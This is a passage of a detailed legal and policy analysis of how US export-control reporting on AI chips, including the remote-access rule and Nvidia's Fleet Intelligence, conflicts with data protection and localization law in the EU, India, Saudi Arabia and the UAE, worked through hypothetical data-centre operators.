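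European governments seem reluctant to copy US controls wholesale. In November 2026, Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries had raised concerns about a US plan to widen Pax Silica, an alliance on AI supply chains, into an economic security pact. One concern was the risk to their regulatory autonomy. Later that month, the EU trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, called the bloc's own export controls "effective" and said there was "no leakage", according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). That dispute was about a US bill that could affect ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, and not about data centres.

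In March 2026, Capacity's *Washington* (2026) reported on draft rules that would have required US approval for AI chip purchases almost anywhere in the world. Conditions for larger clusters could have included site visits and detailed disclosure of business models. The remote-access rule did not impose a general licence requirement on Europe, but if the United States returned to the draft, operators in Frankfurt and elsewhere in Europe could face reporting conditions much like those in Riyadh.

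### What the Frankfurt operator can send

If the operator applies for a licence to keep serving the software company, it can name the company and its Hong Kong parent in the application, give the parent's headquarters, and state that the company rents 800 H100s with a combined TPP of about 12.6 million. None of this is personal data. Before filing, the operator should show the company the draft and ask whether it contains any business secrets. If the company agrees to the disclosure, that largely removes the main objection under the Data Act.

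The operator should leave out the hospital and the bank because their use of the other 1,200 chips is irrelevant to the licence. It should also leave out the names of directors and employees. If BIS asks for the directors' names, the operator can seek their explicit consent or try to rely on the exception for legal claims. In either case, it should record why the names are necessary.

The table applies the same analysis to each type of data, for cases where there is no treaty request and the customer has not waived confidentiality.

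| Data | To Nvidia | To BIS | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip models, serial numbers and count | Yes | Probably yes | Whether Article 32 covers an operator's own inventory |
| Address of the data centre | Yes | Probably yes, except for sensitive defence sites | The same question |
| Names of the software company and its parent | Not needed for a location check | Yes, if this reveals no business secret | Whether a licence application counts as a foreign demand |
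| Names of directors and shareholders | Not needed | Only with consent or another Article 49 exception | Whether the exception for legal claims covers export licences |
| Total compute rented by the software company | Not needed | Yes, on the same terms as its name | Whether a licence application counts as a foreign demand |
| Detailed usage by the hospital or the bank | Only with safeguards for business secrets | Barred if it reveals secrets and the US process fails the Article 32 conditions | Whether court review of BIS decisions is sufficient |
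| Job logs with users' names | Only with a legal basis and a transfer safeguard | Barred on BIS's demand alone | Whether coded logs are personal data for BIS |

A "yes" here means only that the GDPR and the Data Act are unlikely to prevent the disclosure. The tenant's contract may still prevent it, so the operator needs to check the contract separately.

If BIS followed up on 25 January by asking for a description of the software company's models, the operator could ask the German authorities for an opinion. They would have a month to reply, so the answer might come after the licence deadline of 17 February 2027. While it waited, the operator could stay below the threshold by reducing the tenant's allocation to 750 chips.

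## Indian rules on logs, transfers and foreign state access

An operator in Mumbai with the same 2,000 chips and three customers could probably send BIS more information today than the Frankfurt operator could. India's new data protection act will not regulate transfers abroad until May 2027, and it covers only personal data, so it will not apply to a plain list of chips. But the act gives the Indian government broad powers to restrict disclosures to foreign states, and some of the operator's customers must already follow stricter rules.

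### How US duties reach Mumbai

Like the Frankfurt operator, an Indian-owned operator in Mumbai normally needs no licence to import H100s. But the remote-access rule still applies to the software company's 800 chips, and Nvidia would probably require the operator to use Fleet Intelligence.

India's freedom from destination licences could end quickly. The Bureau of Industry and Security's November rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries to the licence requirement after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. If the Secretary of Commerce designated India, the Mumbai operator would need a licence for its next order, but a US-headquartered cloud company in the same city would not, as long as the exporter met the reporting requirements.

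### The Digital Personal Data Protection Act

India's parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in August 2023. The Act calls an organization that decides why and how to process personal data a "data fiduciary", and a company that processes data on a fiduciary's behalf a "data processor". The Mumbai operator is a data fiduciary for its own records of customers' directors and contacts. It is probably only a processor for the patient data that the hospital uploads.

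The act excludes personal data that Indian law requires someone to make public, so it probably does not cover the names of an Indian company's directors in the national company register. The GDPR, by contrast, protects names even in public registers. The exclusion may not cover the directors of the Hong Kong parent, because no Indian law requires anyone to publish their names.

#### What is in force

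The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology's *Digital Personal Data Protection Rules, 2025* (2025) implement the act and take effect in three stages. The rules setting up a Data Protection Board took effect immediately, and those on registering "consent managers", which help people manage their consents, followed after a year. Most of the others, including the rules on transfers, take effect eighteen months after publication. DPDP Wiki's *Rule 15* gives the date as 13 May 2027. According to PIB, the Indian government's press office, the ministry notified the rules on 14 November 2025, a day after the date printed on them, so this last group might take effect on 14 May 2027 instead.

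Many Indian lawyers already write contracts as if the transfer rules applied. Dhumal criticized this practice in *The DPDP cross-border transfer rules aren't live yet* (September 2026), noting that the government had not published a list of restricted countries. The government did issue an order under the act soon afterwards. The order covers data audits and consent for children and people with disabilities, according to India Briefing's *DPDP Order 2026 Clarifies Consent and Data Audit Requirements in India* (2026).

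Until May 2027, rules from 2011 protect "sensitive" personal data, such as passwords, bank details and medical records. A company generally needs permission to disclose such data to a third party, and may send it abroad only to a recipient that protects it equally well. The rules do not treat a director's name and job title as sensitive.

#### Transfers and disclosure to foreign states

Section 16 of the act will let the government restrict transfers of personal data to countries it names. Transfers to all other countries remain lawful unless another Indian law forbids them. This is much more permissive than the GDPR, which requires a ground for every transfer. If India named the United States, the operator could no longer send personal data there for processing, even to Nvidia. That would disrupt so much ordinary business that India seems unlikely to do it over chip reports.

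Rule 15 is more precise. It will let the government set requirements for making personal data available to "any foreign State", its agencies, or any person or entity under its control. BIS is an agency of a foreign state. The government could, for example, require operators to notify an Indian ministry or obtain its approval before sending personal data to BIS. It could issue a general order for everyone or a special order for one company.

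The words "making such personal data available" apply whether or not the foreign agency demanded the data. An operator that put directors' names in a licence application would be making those names available to BIS, so an order under Rule 15 could cover the application.

Rule 15 applies less clearly to Nvidia. The company needs US export licences, but it is private, and a government does not normally control a company just by regulating it. The operator could therefore probably send personal data to Nvidia without meeting requirements that applied to transfers to BIS. An order could close this gap by covering data that the sender knows a company will pass on to a foreign government.

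#### Data that may have to stay in India

Rule 13 will apply only to "significant data fiduciaries", which the government will designate. It will bar them from transferring certain personal data, and "the traffic data pertaining to its flow", out of India. The government will specify the personal data on the recommendation of a committee that includes its own officials. The rule has no practical effect until the government designates companies and specifies data.

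If the government designated a large hospital chain that included the operator's customer, and specified patient records, the hospital would have to make sure that the operator kept those records in India. A data centre in Mumbai could easily do this. Keeping the traffic data in India would be harder. The rules do not define "traffic data", but under India's Information Technology Act of 2000 it includes the origin, destination, time and size of a communication.

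Fleet Intelligence sends Nvidia internet addresses, hostnames and readings of traffic between chips, none of which contains a patient's name. But if the hospital had a group of servers to itself, the readings could show when and how quickly its data moved between chips, and a cautious lawyer might consider them traffic data about the flow of patient records. The operator could avoid the question by sending Nvidia only chip identities and reply times, if Nvidia allowed it.

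#### Consent and retention

The act's consent rules may affect the operator more than Rule 15 does, because they apply without a further order. From May 2027, a company may process personal data only with the person's consent or for one of the "legitimate uses" listed in the act. One of these uses covers legal duties to disclose information to the Indian state, and another covers foreign judgments on contractual or civil claims. A US export licence application fits neither, and the list has no general "legitimate interests" ground like the one in the GDPR.

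The operator will therefore probably need consent before it gives BIS the Hong Kong directors' names. Another legitimate use covers data that people provide voluntarily for a stated purpose, so the operator could ask the directors for their details for the BIS application. Getting consent from every hospital employee named in a job log would be much harder.

The 2025 Rules also conflict with US export rules on how long to keep records. From May 2027, a data fiduciary must keep personal data, related traffic data and processing logs for at least one year, and make sure its cloud provider does too. It must then erase them unless another law requires it to keep them longer. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, but an Indian regulator may not accept a US rule as "any other law for the time being in force". The operator can reduce this problem by replacing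 usernames with company-level totals before the one-year period ends. A record that the software company had 750 chips in March contains no personal data, so the operator can keep it for five years.

Enforcement may be slow at first. Under the act, the Data Protection Board investigates breaches and imposes penalties. Chaudhary's *India's Data Protection Board* (August 2026) reported that the board had been legally established but did not exist in practice. The government has until May 2027 to get it working.

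### The CERT-In directions

The Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) is the government agency that handles cyber incidents. Its *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022) have been in force since 2022 and apply to data centres, cloud providers and almost every other company. Failing to comply can lead to a fine or up to a year in prison.

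#### Logs, and whether a copy may go abroad

Companies must keep logs of all their computer systems for a rolling period of 180 days "within the Indian jurisdiction". On 5 December 2026, the Mumbai operator therefore had to hold logs going back to 8 June. CERT-In's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) On Cyber Security Directions of 28.04.2022* give examples such as firewall, database, application and remote-login logs, and explain that which logs to keep depends on the company's sector. The examples do not include chip telemetry, but CERT-In does not present the list as complete. Because the Fleet Intelligence agent keeps only recent readings on each server, a cautious operator would copy them to other storage in India and keep them for 180 days.

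The directions do not forbid sending a copy of the logs abroad. According to CERT-In's answer to question 35, companies may store logs outside India "also", as long as they can produce them for the agency within a reasonable time. Khaitan & Co's *Decoding the New CERT-In Directions* (2022) concludes that companies may store a copy abroad.

Linklaters, another law firm, is more doubtful about how far the FAQs relax the directions. The next FAQ answer says service providers with users in India must maintain their logs "in Indian jurisdiction", and the firm thinks the government is unlikely to have meant to weaken localization. The FAQs also state that they are not a legal document, so they cannot override the directions.

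The two firms' disagreement matters most to a company that wants to keep its only set of logs outside India, for example in Singapore. An operator that keeps a complete set in Mumbai and sends an extract to Nvidia or BIS complies under either firm's reading. It still has to check the extract for personal data and customers' secrets.

#### Customer records

Data centres and cloud providers must also record certain details about each customer, and keep them for at least five years after the customer leaves:

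- the customer's validated name, address and contact numbers;
- the dates and purpose of the rental;
- the internet addresses that the customer uses, and the email and internet addresses with which it registered;
- the customer's "ownership pattern".

The directions therefore already require the Mumbai operator to keep much of the information BIS wants about the software company. They specify where the operator must keep logs, but not where it must keep these records.

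However, the ownership record may not be detailed enough for BIS. CERT-In's FAQs take "ownership pattern" to mean basic information, such as whether the customer is a company or a partnership, and brief details of its key managers, but the remote-access rule requires checks on direct and indirect owners. If the operator recorded only "private limited company, two directors", it would satisfy CERT-In's interpretation but still not know about the parent in Hong Kong. It could fix this with one form asking for the customer's ultimate parent and where that parent is headquartered.

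CERT-In says that the duty to report cyber incidents overrides any confidentiality clause in a contract. The duty comes from an Indian statute and concerns reports to an Indian agency, so the operator cannot use it to justify giving customer records to BIS. CERT-In also says that it requests information case by case, with no standing arrangement for continuous supply. The 2022 directions therefore give little support for sending the customer list to a US agency every six months.

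### Payment data, government cloud contracts and the IndiaAI Mission

The bank is subject to the strictest localization rule now in force. In April 2018 the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, ordered payment system operators to store their payment data only in India. The order covers full transaction details, including customer and account information, and operators must ensure that their service providers comply. They may also store data abroad for the foreign leg of a payment. Guidance from 2019 lets companies process payments abroad if they delete the foreign copy and return the data to India within a day. It allows them to share data with an overseas regulator only in suitable cases and with the Reserve Bank's approval.

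The phrase "only in India" forbids a foreign copy unless the Reserve Bank allows one. If the bank trains a fraud-detection model on card payments, the operator must not send records of those payments to BIS or Nvidia. Chip serial numbers and temperatures are not payment data, and a location check does not require payment data. Diagnostic files are riskier, because an engineer might send a US supplier the contents of a crashed server's memory, which could contain thousands of transactions. The operator's staff should inspect such files before they leave India.

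The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology approves cloud providers for government work on terms that require services and data to stay in India. If the hospital were public, those terms could apply to its patient records and computed results. The contract's definition of customer data determines whether they also cover hardware readings. The operator should ask the hospital to exclude chip identity and location explicitly from that definition before Nvidia requires the operator to report them.

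The operator might also rent chips through the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme worth more than $1 billion according to Arab News' *India joins US-led initiative to build secure technology supply chains powering AI*. The mission obtains computing power mainly by approving private providers, which offer chips at agreed rates. It subsidizes up to 40 per cent of the price for start-ups, researchers and public bodies. Because the provider owns the chips, it would be responsible for any report to Nvidia or BIS.

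This arrangement gives the Indian government a direct interest in usage data. If a start-up used 200 of the operator's chips to train a state-backed language model, a usage report to BIS would reveal information about an Indian public programme as well as a customer. The operator should check its agreement with the mission for confidentiality and data-location clauses, and consult officials before reporting more than the number and location of its chips.

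### What the US and India have agreed

In February 2026 the United States and India announced a framework for an interim trade agreement. The Ministry of Commerce & Industry's *United States-India Joint Statement* (2026) says they will "significantly increase trade in technology products", including graphics processing units (the type of chip at issue here). They also agreed to cooperate on export controls. Neither commitment mentions chip tracking, customer lists or reports to BIS.

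The governments promised to address "discriminatory or burdensome practices" in digital trade but left the detailed rules to a later, broader agreement. The Week's *The last mile home* (2026) reported in June that data localization was still under discussion and that India was prioritizing its own authority over digital governance. A future agreement might limit India's power to keep data in the country. Such a limit would make it easier to send data to Nvidia but would not necessarily give BIS a right to receive it.

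The interim agreement is not yet binding. In October, India's commerce minister said the text was final and in legal drafting (The New Indian Express, *Piyush Goyal says first tranche of India-US trade pact finalised*, 2026). As of 3 November, nobody had signed it (IANS, *White House lists India among trade deals 'secured' by Trump*, 2026). By late November, changes to US tariffs had led to further talks (Deccan Chronicle, *India-US Trade Pact and Tariffs*, 2026).

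India also joined the US-led Pax Silica alliance at a summit in New Delhi in February. India and the US said in a related joint statement that they intended to cooperate on "access to compute and processors for AI", according to IANS's *US, India bet big on AI, reject fear politics*. The International Trade Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, has since welcomed India's participation in its programme to promote exports of American AI technology. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, contrasts Pax Silica's promise of access for trusted partners with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have restricted India's access to advanced chips.

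These statements make it less likely that the United States will impose a general licence requirement on India, but they do not exempt Indian operators from the remote-access rule or authorize Indian companies to disclose personal data. The two governments could use their promised cooperation on export controls to agree which agency receives reports and what the reports contain.

In *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published in the Indian technology magazine DQIndia, Mike Flynn warned that chip tracking would drive customers away from American technology. Flynn works for the Information Technology Industry Council, a US trade association, so the article is evidence of American industry's fears about foreign buyers, not of what Indian companies or officials think.

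### What the Mumbai operator can send

The table assumes that the operator's contracts allow each disclosure. The middle column describes Indian law as of early December 2026. The last column includes both duties with a fixed start date and powers that India may never use.

| Data | Restriction today | From May 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip models, serial numbers, count and location | None under the general data rules | None under the data protection act |
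| Names of the software company and its parent, and its 800 chips | None under the general data rules | None under the data protection act |
| Names of the Hong Kong directors | Usually none, as they are not sensitive data | Probably consent; India could add conditions for disclosure to BIS |
| Job logs with users' names | A set must stay in India for 180 days; a copy may go abroad if it contains no sensitive or otherwise restricted data | Probably consent; at least a year's retention; possible conditions for BIS |
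| The bank's payment data | Must stay in India, with narrow exceptions | The same |
| The hospital's patient data | Permission and equal protection abroad; stricter terms if it is a public hospital | Consent or a listed use; India could forbid the data to leave |

The operator needs a BIS licence by 17 February 2027 to keep all 800 of the software company's chips in service. That is nearly three months before the new transfer and consent rules take effect. The operator can limit its application to the same company-level facts as the Frankfurt operator's.

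If BIS grants the licence but requires a report every six months, later reports will come under the new rules. The operator should therefore ask BIS to accept company names and computing totals instead of individuals' names. If BIS insists on the directors' names, the operator should get their consent before accepting the condition. It should also ask for wording that lets it delay a report while it seeks any approval India may later require.

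## Saudi and Emirati data rules and the terms of their chip deals

Buyers in Saudi Arabia, and most buyers in the United Arab Emirates, need US permission to import advanced AI chips, so BIS can require reports as a condition of delivery. It did so in November 2025 for Humain, a Saudi state-owned AI company, and for G42, an AI group based in Abu Dhabi. The detailed conditions are not public, but it is still possible to work out from the two countries' data laws which kinds of report would conflict with them.

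### Personal data in Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law took effect in September 2023. Enforcement began a year later, according to *Saudi Arabia*, a guide by the law firm CMS. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA) supervises the law, which covers any data that could identify an individual, directly or indirectly. Lawrbit's *Personal Data Protection Law* (2024), a copy of the law, lists names, contact numbers and bank card numbers as examples. A list of chips or customer companies normally falls outside the law.

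An operator that wants to give BIS a person's name has to satisfy two sets of rules, one on disclosing personal data to anyone and one on sending it abroad.

#### Disclosure to a foreign agency

In the English text from Saudi Arabia's investment ministry, MISA (2025), Article 15 allows disclosure in six situations. For example, an operator may disclose data if the person consents, or if the operator has a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's and the data is not sensitive. An operator may also disclose data when a "Public Entity" requests it for security purposes or to carry out another law. BIS cannot use this provision because the data law defines a public entity as a Saudi body.

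Saudi law defines disclosure broadly, as enabling anyone other than the controller or processor to access, collect or use personal data by any means, according to PwC's *Kingdom of Saudi Arabia Personal Data Protection Law Series*. Showing a US inspector job logs on a screen in Riyadh would therefore count as disclosure, even if no file left the building. PwC adds that opening Saudi data from abroad may count as a transfer, so giving an auditor in Washington a remote login could fall under the transfer rules.

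Article 16 restricts some of the disclosures that Article 15 allows. Even with the person's consent, an operator may not disclose data if doing so would harm the kingdom's reputation, conflict with its interests or affect its relations with another state. It also forbids disclosures that involve "a violation of an obligation". The text leaves unclear whether that phrase includes contractual obligations. If it does, an operator that broke a confidentiality clause by naming a customer's employee would break the data law too.

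#### Sending the data abroad

The transfer rules are in Article 29 and in a regulation that SDAIA reissued in September 2024. Together they normally require four things:

1. The transfer serves a permitted purpose.
2. It does not prejudice national security or the kingdom's vital interests.
3. The destination protects personal data at least as well as Saudi law does, in SDAIA's assessment.
4. The operator sends only the minimum data needed.

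An operator could probably show that a report to BIS has a permitted purpose. One such purpose is serving the kingdom's interests, and PwC gives economic development as an example. The Saudi government declared 2026 the "Year of Artificial Intelligence", so it would struggle to argue that access to AI chips does not serve those interests.

The third requirement is much harder to meet. SDAIA had not published a list of approved countries when King & Spalding's *International Personal Data Transfers under Saudi Arabia's Data Protection Law* appeared in November 2025. Without a listing, an operator must fit its transfer into one of the regulation's exempt cases, adopt an approved safeguard and carry out a risk assessment. King & Spalding describe the three cases most relevant to international companies, and a report to an export-control agency fits none of them: central operations within a multinational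 group, a direct service or benefit to the person concerned, and scientific research.

The safeguards are standard contractual clauses, binding rules within a corporate group, and a certificate showing that the recipient complies with Saudi data law. They suit companies better than governments, and BIS is unlikely to apply for a certificate. Applicants outside the kingdom are eligible under rules that SDAIA issued in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority issued rules*.

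An operator therefore appears to have no dependable way to send individuals' names to BIS. A director's consent would permit the disclosure, but the two firms do not list consent among the purposes or exempt cases for transfers. In Frankfurt, explicit consent can justify the transfer as well.

A treaty or other agreement between the US and Saudi governments could give the operator a permitted purpose for transferring the data, because performing an obligation under an agreement to which the kingdom is a party qualifies as one. The operator would still need an adequate destination or an exemption. The governments would have to deal with both points, for instance by having SDAIA assess the protections that BIS applies to the data.

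The Saudi subsidiary of an American cloud company has more freedom to transfer data. It could send billing contacts to its parent under the standard clauses, using the case that permits transfers for central operations. If BIS then asked the parent for the contacts, the same test would apply again, because PwC read the procedure as covering every later transfer of the data.

The usual maximum fine is 5 million riyals, or about $1.3 million. A court or committee may double it for a repeat offence. A company waiting for thousands of chips might worry more about BIS than about that fine. Disclosing sensitive data, such as health records, to harm someone or for personal gain is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison.

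### Government and bank data that stays in the kingdom

According to King & Spalding, Saudi law does not generally require personal data to stay in the country, contrary to common belief. The firm notes that separate local rules apply to other data, such as state secrets.

Saudi government bodies classify their data at four levels, from public to top secret, according to the harm that disclosure would cause. They can classify information that contains no personal data. For example, the interior ministry could treat the number of chips it rents at a site as secret. A 2011 law makes it a crime to disclose classified government information.

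The National Cybersecurity Authority's 2020 cloud controls also required cloud providers serving government bodies or critical infrastructure operators to run the service from inside the kingdom, including the systems used for monitoring and support. That complicates the use of Fleet Intelligence, which sends its readings to Nvidia's cloud. The authority has been revising its controls since 2024, so an operator needs to check whether the current version still contains this requirement. DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026) lists draft non-binding AI cybersecurity guidelines that cover risks from outside suppliers.

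The Saudi central bank, which regulates the kingdom's banks, expects them to use cloud services located in the country unless it approves an exception. This policy concerns the location of a bank's data and computing, so it should not prevent an operator from reporting a chip's serial number, but it would be a serious obstacle to exporting a bank's job logs.

These rules already matter for Humain. According to DGA Group, the Saudi Ministry of Commerce has adopted Humain's cluster of Nvidia B300 chips. If Humain's US terms require it to describe how each customer uses its chips, as the terms for validated data centres do, it would have to tell the US Commerce Department about the ministry's work. Nobody has reported that this has happened, but a Saudi company would want its licence to include an exception for customers such as ministries.

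### The data embassy proposal

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let foreign law govern data in certain Saudi facilities. These facilities are often called "data embassies" because their data would have some of the legal protection of an embassy's files. Finance minister Mohammed Al-Jadaan had raised the idea at the World Economic Forum in January 2025, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

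The draft is not law, so an operator cannot rely on it yet. CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* describes it as not enacted, DGA Group's July 2026 list of new Saudi instruments does not include it, and no enactment has been publicly reported since.

The draft describes three types of hub. According to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025), a foreign government (the "Guest Country") would be the sole operator of a private hub. A company would run an extended hub under the guest country's law and an arrangement with that country. A virtual hub would be an ordinary Saudi provider's data centre where the law of a chosen foreign state would govern customers' content. Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025) describes data embassies as private data centres that would host a foreign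 entity's data, applications and services under foreign law.

Bloomberg suggested, according to the business news service EnterpriseAM, that the proposed data embassies could give the United States control over computing power in the kingdom and so keep that power from China. If the United States were the guest country, US law would govern the data in the hub, and Saudi transfer rules might no longer restrict what an operator could report to BIS.

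The results would depend on the guest country. If Germany sponsored a hub outside Riyadh for its companies, the operator might have to follow the EU's restrictions on foreign authorities' access to data, while the chips would still need a US licence because they were in Saudi Arabia. A private hub could also make inspections harder, because BIS might need permission to enter from the guest government as well as from Saudi Arabia. The proposal would let the parties choose which data law applied, but the US reporting duty would remain, and the chosen law might be stricter than Saudi law.

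### Humain's unpublished reporting terms

The US Commerce Department approved chip exports to Humain and G42 on 19 November 2025, as Pietsch reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department* (2025). Each company could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell-generation GB300s. Blackwell chips can sign their replies to Fleet Intelligence, so Humain could in principle give stronger evidence of its inventory than an operator with H100s.

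The public knows very little about what Humain must report. The US Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". BIS was "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" and would monitor compliance. That wording suggests the parties were still settling the details when the department announced the approvals.

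Two months later, the Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) called the requirements a "vague mandate" and urged the department to publish them. Its author, Mohammed Soliman, favours more exports to the Gulf and wants certainty for investors. He calls 35,000 chips modest because a one-gigawatt data centre needs roughly 500,000. Each approval therefore covers about 7 per cent of such a site. The requirements BIS set for Humain's first order could become the starting point for much larger ones.

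Publication would also let SDAIA and Humain's customers judge whether the terms are compatible with Saudi law. A legal reason for not publishing them is that the Export Control Reform Act generally keeps information from licence applications confidential, unless the Secretary of Commerce decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This should reassure foreign customers somewhat, since BIS would not normally publish their names, although the Act does not keep those names from Congress.

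Earlier US rules show the range of what BIS might ask Humain to report. If BIS asked only for the number of chips at each site, Saudi personal-data law would probably not matter, though reporting the number at a secret government site might be a problem. If BIS asked who the customers were and how they used the chips, Humain could usually name companies but might need the Saudi government's permission to name ministries. Providing job logs with users' names would conflict with the transfer rules described above. The terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which of these situations Humain is in, or whether BIS has already given it an exception.

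The public terms allow a firmer answer for the Riyadh operator with 2,000 H100s and validated status, whose next report to BIS is due on 15 January 2027. Data law allows it to list the chips, name the hospital, the bank and the software company, and state how many chips each one rents. It should leave out the directors of the software company's Hong Kong parent and everyone named in the job logs, and it should remove usernames from those logs before a US inspector looks at them. If the hospital belongs to the health ministry, the operator should ask before January whether the hospital's name and chip allocation are classified. If they are, it needs BIS to agree to a vaguer entry, such as "a public body, 400 chips". The bank's contract is a further obstacle, even where data law permits disclosure.

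### The UAE's overlapping data laws

An operator in the UAE first has to establish which data law applies to it. The federal law covers most of the country, but two financial centres have their own laws, and health and banking data have special rules.

#### The federal law

The UAE enacted its federal data protection law in November 2021 and made a new UAE Data Office responsible for enforcing it, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Middle East’s Big Bet on Artificial Intelligence and Data Security*. Much of the detail depends on executive regulations, which the government had still not issued in 2025. Companies get six months to comply once the regulations are issued. Until then, an operator has the law's principles to plan around but faces little risk of a penalty, so it should check whether the regulations have been issued.

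The law does not apply to government data or to public authorities that hold personal data. It also excludes health and banking data covered by separate legislation, and companies in free zones that have their own data protection laws. For an operator whose customers are a ministry, a hospital and a bank, these exclusions could cover most of the sensitive data it holds.

Where the federal law applies, a company generally needs consent to process personal data unless a listed exception fits, such as performing a contract with the person or complying with other UAE laws. Complying with a US export rule does not count as complying with a UAE law, and there is no general exception for legitimate interests. A company may send data abroad if the destination gives adequate protection. Otherwise, it may do so with the person's express consent, provided that this does not conflict with the UAE's public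 or security interests. A Hong Kong director's consent could therefore allow a company in Abu Dhabi to include their data in a BIS licence application, but the same consent would probably not be enough in Riyadh.

#### The two financial centres

The Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC) and Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM) are free zones with their own civil and commercial laws. They house many banks and investment firms but few large data centres. A bank in the DIFC remains subject to the DIFC's data law when it rents chips from an operator elsewhere in the UAE.

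Article 28 of the DIFC's 2020 data protection law covers requests from public authorities with power over a company or its corporate group. It is not limited to UAE authorities, so it could cover requests from BIS. Before handing over personal data, the company must take reasonable care to establish that the request is valid and proportionate. It must also assess the risk to the people concerned and reduce that risk where appropriate, for example by deleting names. Where reasonably practicable, it must get a written, binding assurance that the authority will respect those people's rights.

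The DIFC's rule is more workable than Article 48 of the GDPR because it doesn't require a treaty. Suppose BIS asked for the names of everyone at the bank who had used a certain group of chips. The bank could ask why BIS needed the names, offer job titles instead, and request a letter limiting how BIS would use the information. It would have to record BIS's answer and still meet the DIFC's ordinary transfer rules. BIS doesn't have to write the letter, but the rule requires one only "where reasonably practicable", so the bank could sometimes share the data without it.

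ADGM's 2021 regulations follow the GDPR's transfer rules more closely, so an ADGM bank facing the same request would have much the same argument about "legal claims" as an operator in Frankfurt.

#### Health and bank records

The strictest localization rule is in a 2019 UAE federal law on health data. It forbids anyone to store, process or transfer health information outside the UAE if the information relates to services provided in the country, unless a ministerial decision allows it. A 2021 decision lists exceptions for matters such as telemedicine, laboratory samples and insurance claims, but none is designed for export controls. A violation carries a fine of 500,000 to 700,000 dirhams (roughly $136,000 to $191,000).

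Diagnostic files could reveal health information, as they could payment data in India, but a chip's temperature is not health information, even if the chip is processing X-rays. An operator can fairly easily leave diagnostic files out of a report to BIS, because no current US rule clearly requires them.

The UAE central bank's outsourcing rules require banks to keep the main record of customer data in the country. They also restrict sharing confidential data abroad without the central bank's agreement and the customer's consent. An operator can comply by reporting only hardware data and totals.

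### Microsoft, G42 and the assurance agreement

US officials began negotiating special terms for G42 well before the 2025 approval because they worried about its past ties to Chinese companies. In 2024, Microsoft said it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 (Varma, *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports*). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined the board, and G42 agreed to run its applications on Microsoft's cloud.

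Microsoft and G42 also signed an Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement. They were the only parties, but they drew it up in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It committed them to follow US and international rules on trade, security and the responsible use of AI. Press accounts at the time said G42 would also remove Chinese equipment from its operations. Microsoft called the agreement binding, but the text is not public.

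The agreement is a contract between two companies, not between states, so it would not give G42 a legal right to disclose information that UAE law protects. However, the two governments' consent makes it unlikely that either would prosecute G42 for doing what the agreement requires. G42's customers did not sign the agreement and cannot read it, so a hospital that rents computing from G42 cannot tell whether it lets Microsoft see who G42's customers are.

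G42 has since built a controlled setting for American chips, called the Regulated Technology Environment. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) does not name G42 here, but notes that certain UAE companies have created compliance frameworks to meet enhanced US requirements on physical security, cybersecurity and preventing diversion, which were attached to earlier authorizations. The law firm expects such frameworks to shape what the US government asks of other companies in the region, so an operator in Riyadh or Dubai may have to copy standards whose details it cannot see.

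Keeping regulated chips in a separate, controlled environment would make it easier for G42 to comply with data law, because it could limit inspections and reports to those chips and move customers with secret work elsewhere. How much usage data leaves the environment, and who receives it, is not public.

### The July 2026 rule for the UAE

On 10 July 2026, BIS replaced case-by-case licensing with a list for the UAE's most important buyers. Companies on the list can receive advanced chips without a licence, but exports to everyone else still require one. The table shows who qualifies under the rule, as published in the Federal Register.

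| Recipient in the UAE | Chips without a licence? | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Excludes state-owned companies, contractors and grantees |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and X.AI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | No expiry date |
| G42 and its subsidiary Core42 | Yes | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS gives notice |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi technology investor | No | BIS intends to review licence applications favourably |
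| Other companies | No | May ask to join the list |

A company that asks to join should get a decision within 30 days. BIS considers the company's compliance capabilities and track record, so an applicant would have to describe its controls and might choose to offer customer information as evidence. BIS does not specify in the rule what it expects. It predicts that the changes together will reduce licence applications by about 50 a year.

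The rule does not require reports on customers or their use of the chips. The exporter must still keep records, and BIS has an export control officer in the country. Being on the list also does not override the rules on end uses and end users in part 744 of the export regulations, which now include the remote-access rule. G42 would therefore need a licence to provide a large volume of computing to a Chinese-owned company, even on chips that were exported without a licence.

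The exemption applies only if the company that receives the chips and "all end users" are on the list. If cloud customers counted as end users, G42 could not rent licence-free chips to a hospital that is not on the list. They probably don't count, because the export regulations generally describe an end user as the person abroad who receives and ultimately uses the item, and a cloud customer never receives the chip. But the rule does not address cloud customers, so it would be prudent for G42 to ask BIS.

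#### What happened to G42's earlier conditions

The July rule may have ended G42's reporting duties under the November 2025 approval. Licence conditions lapse once the recipient no longer needs a licence for the items, and G42 has not needed one since 10 July. Saudi buyers, including Humain, still need licences.

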